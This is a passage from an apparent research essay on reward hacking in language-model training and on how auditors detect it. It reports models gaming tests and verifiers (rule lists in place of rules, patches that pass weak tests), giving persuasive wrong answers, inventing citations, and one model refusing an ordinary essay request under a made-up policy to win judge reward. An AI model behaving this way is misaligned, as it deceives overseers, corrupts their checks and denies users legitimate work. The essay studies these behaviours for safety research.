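Distinguishing two uses of ground truth resolves much of the disagreement. A reward source needs information about the right answer to reward correctness, and an auditor needs it to see when the reward diverges from correctness. Either can have this information without the other. In the original reading experiment, the auditor had it, but the reward model did not.

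| Training setup | What the reward source could check | What the auditor's answers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, original | Only how the argument sounded | Correctness flat, false positives up about 24 points |
| Reading, full story restored | The argument against the story | Accuracy up from 49% to 72%, no human study |
| Programming, two tests | Simple inputs only | Correctness nearly flat, false positives up 18.3 points |
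| Either task, trained on R* | The right answer itself | Correctness up, a much smaller rise in false positives |

The reward source's information affects whether an exploit develops, so the original finding holds only in a narrower form. The reading experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward source cannot check the answers. It doesn't show that this happens when the reward source can check them, and the rerun suggests that a model will then get more reward by being right. Even the narrower finding may depend on the model and its instructions. The programming experiment is stronger evidence for the original finding, because the false positive rate rose even though the reward contained some real information about correctness.

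What the auditor knows affects whether the exploit can be seen, and the critique does not undermine the finding on this point. The answer key showed that the evaluators were accepting more wrong answers, which is true whatever taught the model to write them. Chandna and colleagues relied on the same key. The reward rose in both the faulty run and the repaired one, and they could tell the two apart only by comparing the answers with the key.

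Unlike the reward model, the human evaluators could read the passage, but three minutes was not enough time to check a fluent argument against its 5,000 tokens. The people who wrote the answer key had no time limit and could make that check, so the key provided ground truth that access to the passage alone did not.

Training on the right answers is difficult because it requires reviewing thousands of examples, whereas Wen and colleagues needed only 250 questions per task to expose the problem. An auditor can therefore use ground truth where the reward source can't. Once a developer trains on the auditor's answers, the auditor will need others.

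### Later studies with people

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, in which people judge a model's answers before and after training and their verdicts are checked against an answer key. The closest later study is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to give shopping advice. It is especially useful here because the chatbot did not need to guess, unlike the model in the reading experiment. The chatbot could see a table of each product's true features and prices, but the customer, who was the source of its reward, could not.

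They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was trained on feedback given right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other was trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next, including whether the product met the customer's needs. Another language model played the customer and gave the feedback for both versions, so neither was trained on human approval.

Two hundred people then used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the service once after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues computed the true value of each decision, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided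 by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, even though one had left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, the first ratings had no significant correlation with the true value of people's decisions. Approval ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the better chatbot, but checking against the list of product features showed a clear difference. Another chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback, built on the older Llama-2-7B, gave similarly bad advice, claiming that two products had 8K resolution when neither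 did.

This supports the view that known answers expose persuasion, and it shows persuasion developing in a model that had the facts. It is weaker evidence that training on human approval causes persuasion, because the feedback was simulated and people did not try the chatbot as it was before training. The evidence of change during training comes from simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their decisions fell. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top rating from evaluators, and all four kinds of misleading language tracked became more common. Unlike Wen and colleagues, however, the study counted misleading language rather than wrong answers that people accepted.

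Citations can be checked without a special answer key, since anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages, which include training on human preferences, to 56.7% after them. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, so it could not detect that many of the cited works did not exist. It scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

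The lookup establishes that the citations are false and that they became more common with training. But no people rated these answers, and Naboulsi did not vary the reward, so he can't say whether the model learned to invent citations because a rater or reward model scored them highly. Models that have learned to follow instructions might invent citations just because the prompt asks for some. One of his predictions also failed, as invention did not rise most on the questions where he expected the incentive to be strongest.

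## Is legibility a property of the reward source or of the available ground truth?

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, someone had a good way to check the results, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether an exploit would have been visible without one. The table shows all four combinations of reward source and check.

| | Someone has an adequate check | Nobody has an adequate check |
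|---|---|---|
| A program issues the reward | Exploits come to light | Disputed |
| Raters issue the reward | Exploits come to light | Exploits stay hidden |

When a program issued the reward and a check was available, hidden tests exposed the lookup compiler in SpecBench and an exact oracle exposed the padded explanations. When raters issued the reward and a check was available, the answer key in Wen and colleagues' study showed that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. When raters issue the reward and nobody has a check, both hypotheses predict that exploits stay hidden, so those cases can't help to choose between them. The remaining case is a program that issues the reward without an adequate check. If legibility comes from the program, exploits should be visible there too.

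Exploits that nobody can see are hard to study. Researchers get around this by building a stronger check later and running it on work that a program has already accepted. The reward source stays the same, so if a fault becomes visible only then, the new check must have revealed it.

### Bug fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers screened for quality. An agent gets a bug report and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the same bug.

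Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first took the passing patches of three coding agents and ran all the existing test files in each project. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers had changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed the fuller set of tests.

They then had a language model write new tests to compare the behaviour of each agent's patch with that of the developers' own. The tests found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One patch was meant to stop a geometry library from reporting an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent switched off the check in the situation where the error arose. This removed the false error, but the library then accepted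 points that did have imaginary coordinates. A test that tried to create such a point exposed the fault.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They had a language model write tests for untested code near each fix. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, then wrote more tests to catch them. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents, and rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

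In one of these tasks, the code had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that did not convert other types of values to text. Yu and colleagues exposed all 25 by trying a non-text password.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks, using its failures to improve later attempts. At least one patch passed the tests for 14 of the tasks, which gives the 28.5% figure that often comes up in discussions of this benchmark. That figure is a share of tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues' 19.78% is a share of patches that agents submitted as genuine solutions. No stronger test suite revealed the errors in Rajan's patches, so they are considered wrong mainly because Rajan asked for wrong ones.

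The sample is small and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan got a similar result on R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, where a single attempt succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks. (OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the failed tasks it examined, according to Rajan.)

Rajan also compared the published results of 134 models on the 49 tasks. After an adjustment for difficulty, their pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. Rajan takes this as a sign that models do submit wrong patches that pass, but the weak tasks may also be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings miss. The confidence interval is narrow (11.80 to 16.48), but all 134 models attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding models does not reduce the role of chance in which tasks ended up in each group.

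These studies show that programs had been accepting wrong work without anyone noticing. None of the studies followed a model through training, so they do not show that any agent learned to write such patches from reward.

### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) follows models through training. Its tasks describe some trains and say which are heading east. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks that each gets the right label. A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on.

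Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave their colours and other attributes alone, and apply the model's answer again. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of trains fails because the names in it no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones. Comparing the answer with a stored rule would not work well, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

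OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took this shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and found a real rule on only 3%. Under the original verifier, it would have appeared to solve about 77% of them. The larger GPT-5 took the shortcut only four times in 1,000 tasks, but it sometimes disguised the list as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars. Anyone who knew that the task called for a rule could have spotted the plain lists by reading them, but the verifier's score did not indicate that anything was wrong.

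To test whether the reward causes this habit, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, the training reward and the score after renaming rose together for about 250 steps. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the reward came from the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

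A program issued the reward in both runs. In the first run, someone watching only that reward would have seen steady progress while the model was learning to cheat. The result comes from one small model and one type of puzzle, but it is a clear case of a learned exploit that the program's reward did not reveal.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs look like the best case for programs as a reward source. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics, and its kernel, a small program, checks that a proof establishes its stated theorem. Gupta and Joshi report that Srivastava and Aggarwal's optimistic survey of RLVR groups proof checkers with compilers as things a model cannot trick.

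But the kernel checks only the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. These totals are not error rates, because many of the versions overlap and half of the certified faults are of a single kind in one benchmark.

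Some mistranslations make a statement false. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on a system that writes proofs, gives an example from the Putnam competition. The original problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is an infinite sum. The translation has "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1)/2. The sum for f(1) grows without limit, and Lean assigns such sums the value 0, so the formal statement is that 0 is irrational. The system proved this and 21 other benchmark statements false.

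False statements lower scores because nobody can prove them. A mistranslation can be exploited for reward when it makes the problem too easy, since a valid proof then earns reward without solving the original problem. This happened with Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

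A machine can expose a false statement by proving its negation, but if a statement is true and too easy, someone has to compare it with the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had language models attempt this comparison on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Human correction is more reliable. When the researchers tested provers on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired weakened statements, the provers solved fewer problems than on the original version.

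### Why programs look more transparent

Exploits of programs can therefore stay hidden until someone builds a better check. They still have a reputation for being easy to see, largely because of how developers choose reward sources.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team chooses reward sources for the coding agents it trains, based on how easily someone can check the result of each task. For bug repair, where the code either works or doesn't, the team uses tests. For web pages, which also have to look right, it uses an AI judge with a rubric. It uses feedback from users for everyday work, and has another agent inspect the results of long projects with loose specifications.

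Some definitions tie the reward source to the available ground truth. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines rule-based rewards as deterministic checks of whether a final answer matches the ground truth. Under this definition, a task can have a rule-based reward only if somebody already knows the answer.

If auditors catch more exploits of programs than of raters, the cause may be the program, the checkable task or both, and a raw comparison isn't enough to determine which. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the things being compared.

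Differences in how often people check make the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model exploits the reward in 10% of its outputs, whether the reward comes from a program or from raters. A check catches 80% of the exploits it examines and never raises a false alarm. Auditors check 90% of the outputs that the program rewarded, because rerunning tests is cheap, but only 5% of those that raters rewarded, because expert review is expensive.

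| | Program | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exploits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exploits among the outputs checked | 900 | 50 |
| Exploits found | 720 | 40 |
| Observed exploit rate | 7.2% | 0.4% |

The observed rate is the true rate times the sensitivity of the check times the share of outputs checked, so it is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 7.2% for the program and 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.4% for the raters. The observed rates differ by a factor of 18 because 90% of outputs are checked for the program and only 5% for the raters. Someone who mistook this difference in checking for a property of the source might conclude that models exploit programs 18 times as often or, if they knew the true rates were equal, that exploits of programs are 18 times as easy to see.

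Dividing the number of exploits found by the number of outputs checked gives 8% for both sources, so the apparent difference between them disappears. But this correction works only if auditors pick outputs at random and the checks are equally good for both sources. If expert review caught only 40% of the exploits in the outputs it examined, the corrected rate for raters would be 4%, and programs would again look worse relative to raters than they are.

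Research on exploits is similarly skewed. Gupta and Joshi found that most tasks in their 46 training studies were mathematical, and they found no training studies of how agents exploit the checks on their work. Published exploits are therefore a poor sample of all exploits.

### The case for the reward source

A defender of the source view can accept all of this and still argue that programmatic rewards themselves make tasks easier to check. An auditor can read the program's criterion, rerun the program on thousands of outputs at little cost, and get the same result each time. The auditor can also write more tests from the same specification. Raters apply a standard that is partly unstated and varies from person to person, and asking them again costs money and may produce a different answer.

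Parts of this argument have good evidence. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a large project that gathers its main theorems, and the definitions needed to state them, into a single file. A reader can confirm that the theorems are stated correctly by checking 170 lines, less than 1% of the project, while Lean checks the proofs. Nobody can inspect a rater's standard this way. Generating tests is also cheap. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 on each task whose tests they strengthened. Helff and colleagues needed no new answers for their stronger check, only the observation that a rule should not depend on what the trains are called.

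But a program can give the same wrong verdict every time it is run. Some developers who train models without an answer key treat the model's most common answer to a question as correct and reward answers that match it. The criterion is explicit, the comparison is mechanical and anyone can rerun it. In one such run Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. Rerunning the reward program would only have reproduced the high scores, but checking against the correct answers revealed the collapse. Anyone can also rerun a reward model trained on human ratings, and it too can repeat its errors.

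A written criterion has a similar limit, because it may not match what the designer wanted. The Qwen Team found coding tasks whose tests required a typing error in the output or checked something unrelated to the instructions. An auditor can see the mismatch only by comparing the tests with the purpose of the task. The 170 lines of Lean are useful because the reader knows what the theorem is supposed to state and can make a similar comparison.

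Auditors can generate more tests from the specification, but those tests can be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 tasks that needed repair, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the developers' own correct patch. One test assumed that a function that encodes text decodes it. An AI judge had endorsed many of these faulty tests, and Rajan found the faults by running the tests on the correct patch. Yu and colleagues also relied on correct patches, and still had to fix tests for 53 of the 500 tasks by hand because the tests rejected valid alternatives. In both studies, adding tests took few resources because the ground truth was already available.

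A more serious difference is that raters' standards are unstated. If the designer wants a story that people enjoy, an auditor may have no right answer to check against beyond what people say they enjoy. That makes exploits hard even to define, but the difficulty comes from the task, since having a program score the story would not create a right answer. Wen and colleagues' reading questions did have right answers, and the answer key exposed errors in the raters' judgments even though the raters' standards were unstated.

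The reward source still matters, mostly because it affects how easy it is to obtain or apply ground truth. Programs make this easier, so they are easier to audit. This helps a developer who is choosing a reward source, but it gives no protection unless someone builds the check. The same reasoning implies that investing more in checking rated work should make exploits of raters more visible.

Apart from any effect of cost, training on human approval may also directly make a model's exploits harder for auditors to see than training on a program's reward would, if the auditors have only their own judgement to go on. This effect is the basis for Wen and colleagues' warning about spot-checks. It should be much weaker where auditors have answer keys or hidden tests, because a persuasive answer doesn't change the results of those checks.

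### An experiment that would separate the two

None of the studies described here fully separates the reward source from the available ground truth, though some come close. Helff and colleagues changed only the verifier between runs, but both verifiers were programs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared hand-written matching rules with a small AI verifier on the same kind of mathematics problems. The model learned to exploit the AI verifier, while the rules mainly failed by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected ways. This shows that the source can influence whether an exploit develops. It doesn't show whether exploits of one source are harder to see, because the researchers had a reference to check both against.

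A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and amount of training, and vary only the reward source. Programming problems would work well because both tests and people can judge programs. One copy would earn reward for passing a small set of tests, and another for convincing human raters who have a time limit. A third copy, trained on the correct verdicts, would show how much the model changes when the reward has no fault to exploit. The researchers would hide a large set of gold labels from the models, raters and auditors, and use those labels to determine which outputs were wrong and whether training had made wrongly rewarded outputs more common.

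Auditors would then try to find the exploits without knowing which reward had trained the model. Half would see only the outputs and the rewards they earned. The other half would also have a second check of the same quality for both models, such as a separate set of tests. They could not use the hidden gold labels as this check, because those labels define what counts as an exploit and auditors who had them would find every one by construction.

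The relevant measure is the share of each group's exploits that auditors find. The total number found would be misleading because one reward source may be easier to exploit than another. The auditors would also have to check the same share of outputs from each model to avoid the selection effect in the calculation above.

If legibility depends on ground truth, the second check should sharply raise detection for both models, and detection should differ little between them once auditors have that check. If legibility depends on the reward source, auditors should find more exploits of the program than of the raters, even with equally good checks. The result could also be mixed, with exploits of raters harder to see only for auditors without the second check. That would support the worry about spot-checks, but ground truth would still be the remedy.

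## What makes a check independent enough to trust?

A second check exposes an exploit only if it disagrees with the reward source about the bad work. If both make the same mistake, the auditor sees two good scores and has no reason to look further. Whether a check is independent enough to trust therefore depends on how its errors relate to those of the reward source. A 2017 theory of faulty rewards gives part of the answer.

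### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. Every state has a true reward, equivalent to R*, and an observed reward, equivalent to R. The two are equal unless the state is corrupt. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

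In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can observe the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the faulty sensor. To show how serious this is, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption flips it back. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Without some assumption about the corruption, any learning method therefore has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst possible method.

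Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which an agent can do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true ones. If any of 100 states might be among the corrupt ones, the agent's long-run loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Let q be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state that the designers know to be safe or from more than 2q other states.

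Suppose the agent can observe a state from three places, and at most one of these observers is corrupt (q = 1). If the state's true reward is 0, at least two observers report 0, so the majority is 0 whatever the third reports. With only two observers, one could report 0 and the other 1, and the agent could not tell which to believe. More generally, if at most q of 2q + 1 observers are corrupt, at least q + 1 report the true reward and outvote the rest. The agent can believe a safe observer without a vote.

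The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and that the designers know the limit q. It also assumes that sound observers report true rewards exactly, and that an observer that is sound about one state is sound about all of them. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors, but they expect a supervisor's misjudgements to need a different analysis. AI judges also make misjudgements, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

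The analogy is still useful, because the vote works even if all the corrupt observers give the same wrong answer, as long as there are no more than q of them. Independence still matters because it keeps q small. If one trick fools all three judges on a panel, q is 3, and the auditor needs four more judges who resist the trick, for a total of seven. Adding copies of a fooled judge doesn't help, because each copy adds one to q as well as to the number of observers.

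One corrupt judge can be enough to skew a panel's result if the panel does not take a majority vote. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that, under the standard way of polling a panel, a single corrupted judge can introduce unlimited bias. An average, for example, shifts with every extreme score that judge gives.

### A gold judge with the same weakness

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the reward source and the check failed together. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used these smaller judges to provide the reward for training three chat models. The gold judge rescored the chat models' answers to 1,000 prompts that were not in the chat models' training data.

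The check worked well on the smaller judges that gave a score immediately. The chat models' training reward climbed almost to the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Other small judges, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When these issued the reward, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so the training would have looked successful from the scores alone.

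Liu and colleagues then read the answers. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused and wrote that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It also added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, praise for the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. They found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

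The researchers had expected some manipulation, because earlier trials had produced it, and had put rules against it in the gold judge's instructions. They then rewrote the instructions to target this particular trick, but it still worked on the gold judge.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The trained Llama won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% of those on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. This second Llama restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

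Arena-Hard-V2 is only partly independent of training. Its judge, prompts and scoring method all differ from those used in training, but the judge, GPT-4.1, comes from OpenAI, like the training judge, and it also reads whatever the model writes. The result therefore can't show whether the exploit would work on a judge from another developer. Not every model learned the exploit equally well, as the other two chat models scored lower on this benchmark.

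The weakness probably carried over because Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they left out the reasoning, the chat models exploited the smaller judges in a way that the gold judge did not reward. Yet leaving it out hardly changed how well the smaller of two tested judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect). Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to whether an exploit would work on both a smaller judge and the gold judge.

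Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes the smaller judges more effective. That is true if the aim is to get high scores from the gold judge, but it is a reason for concern for an auditor, because a reward source that closely imitates the check is likely to share its blind spots. In this study, R and G were both high while R* was close to zero.

### A panel from three developers

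Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a more varied check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earned. A panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubric. The panel played no part in issuing the reward.

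Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share measures how much of the model's newly earned credit is undeserved.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
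| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A single lenient panel member keeps a criterion out of the count, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the panel never unanimously rejects something by mistake.

The figures for the strong judge also need some care. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the training judges by how well they agreed with the panel on the untrained model's answers. The strong judge agreed on 92% of criteria, so it stayed close to the panel during training partly because of how it was chosen. The strong judge is also the model that accepted invented policies in Liu and colleagues' study.

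Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. Its members agree with expert graders about as well as expert graders agree with each other, but all three are language models and may share weaknesses with the training judges. One of the paper's findings supports this concern. The training judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly identical. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these mistakes reflect general limitations of marking against a rubric, in which case the panel probably makes them too.

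The researchers therefore also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score rose until the end of training. This is good evidence that the weak judge's reward had stopped tracking quality.

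### When the rubric is wrong

The panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so its rejections reveal only verifier error, in which the judge credits a criterion the answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for rubric error, in which the criteria are incomplete. They asked the panel to compare medical answers from the model before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

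The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that had the judge check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model can meet more of the first kind by writing more, and the trained model's answers became longer, with more claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the rubrics, so this explanation rests on a correlation.

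The judges without a rubric could also be wrong. Someone who wants thorough medical answers might accept a large loss of conciseness, which would make this partly a disagreement about R*. The loss of factual correctness is harder to explain as a matter of taste.

The same three models judged both comparisons, and their verdict reversed when the instructions changed. A shared rubric is therefore a source of error common to every judge that uses it, and adding more such judges doesn't help. HealthBench may miss the same problems, since 76.1% of its weight also goes to things an answer should contain. That could be why its score kept rising for a model whose answers the panel judged less favorably without a rubric.

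### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then measure how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average with the rubric).

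If the averages were −1.1 and −0.9, for instance, the gap would be −0.2. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. The gap always reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

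This measure cannot replace ground truth, though. It cannot identify which answers are exploits, and the main evidence for it is that it agrees with the panel. It also uses the rubric as its standard, so it cannot detect errors in the rubric. In medicine, the measure kept improving until the end of training with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric.

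### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose each of three judges accepts a certain kind of exploit 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three accept it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If their errors are fully correlated, they always accept or reject it together, so all three accept it 20% of the time and the panel is no better than one judge.

The table shows how this affects the value of a unanimous verdict if half of the outputs are exploits and the judges accept every good output. In the middle row, the judges give one shared verdict in 39% of cases and decide independently in the rest, which makes the correlation between any two of them 0.39.

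| Correlation between judges' errors | All three accept an exploit | A unanimously accepted output is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 16.7% |

Judges are independent if, once the auditor knows whether an output is good, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. Good judges can be independent and still agree often, because they are often right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* notes that common methods of combining votes assume independence, and that AI judges often violate this assumption because they share training data, designs, prompts and failure modes.

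The correlation of 0.39 in the table is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used their majority label as the gold label.

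To express the loss of independence as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For his panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth only about 2.6.

The nine judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, only slightly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, some of which used the gold labels. The methods that were reliable recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated.

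Some of the shared errors may be due to the gold labels, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On a test of preferences between answers, the panel was also worth about two votes. These are all simple classification tasks, and newer models may behave differently.

Judges from different developers were still correlated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.603. The correlation was 0.588 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.52 between GPT-4o and Gemini. Mahmoud and colleagues used newer models from the same three developers. If those models had the same correlations, which average 0.57, the panel would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.57), or about 1.4 independent judges.

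Other studies find the same general problem but differ on how much variety among judges helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI judges on product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel also did better than any single judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

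In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and their shared errors did not follow model family or prompt style in any simple way. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using a variety of judges seems to help, but the developer's name is a poor measure of how different two judges are.

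People are more independent of each other than these models are, but Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on his tasks. A panel of human experts therefore needs the same scrutiny.

These correlations all come from ordinary items that nobody optimised to fool a judge. Training selects for outputs that the reward source wrongly accepts, so it may concentrate on the weaknesses that judges share. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the overlap can then be much larger than these averages imply.

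### Testing a check

Overall accuracy can mislead an auditor who is choosing between checks. Suppose the reward source accepts 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are exploits. Check A gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of outputs. Check B is wrong on only 10%, but that 10% is all 100 exploits. Check A flags 70 exploits and 270 good outputs, and an auditor who knows its error rate can use those 340 flags to estimate that there are 100 exploits. Check B flags nothing, so it gives the auditor no sign of the exploits even though it is more accurate overall.

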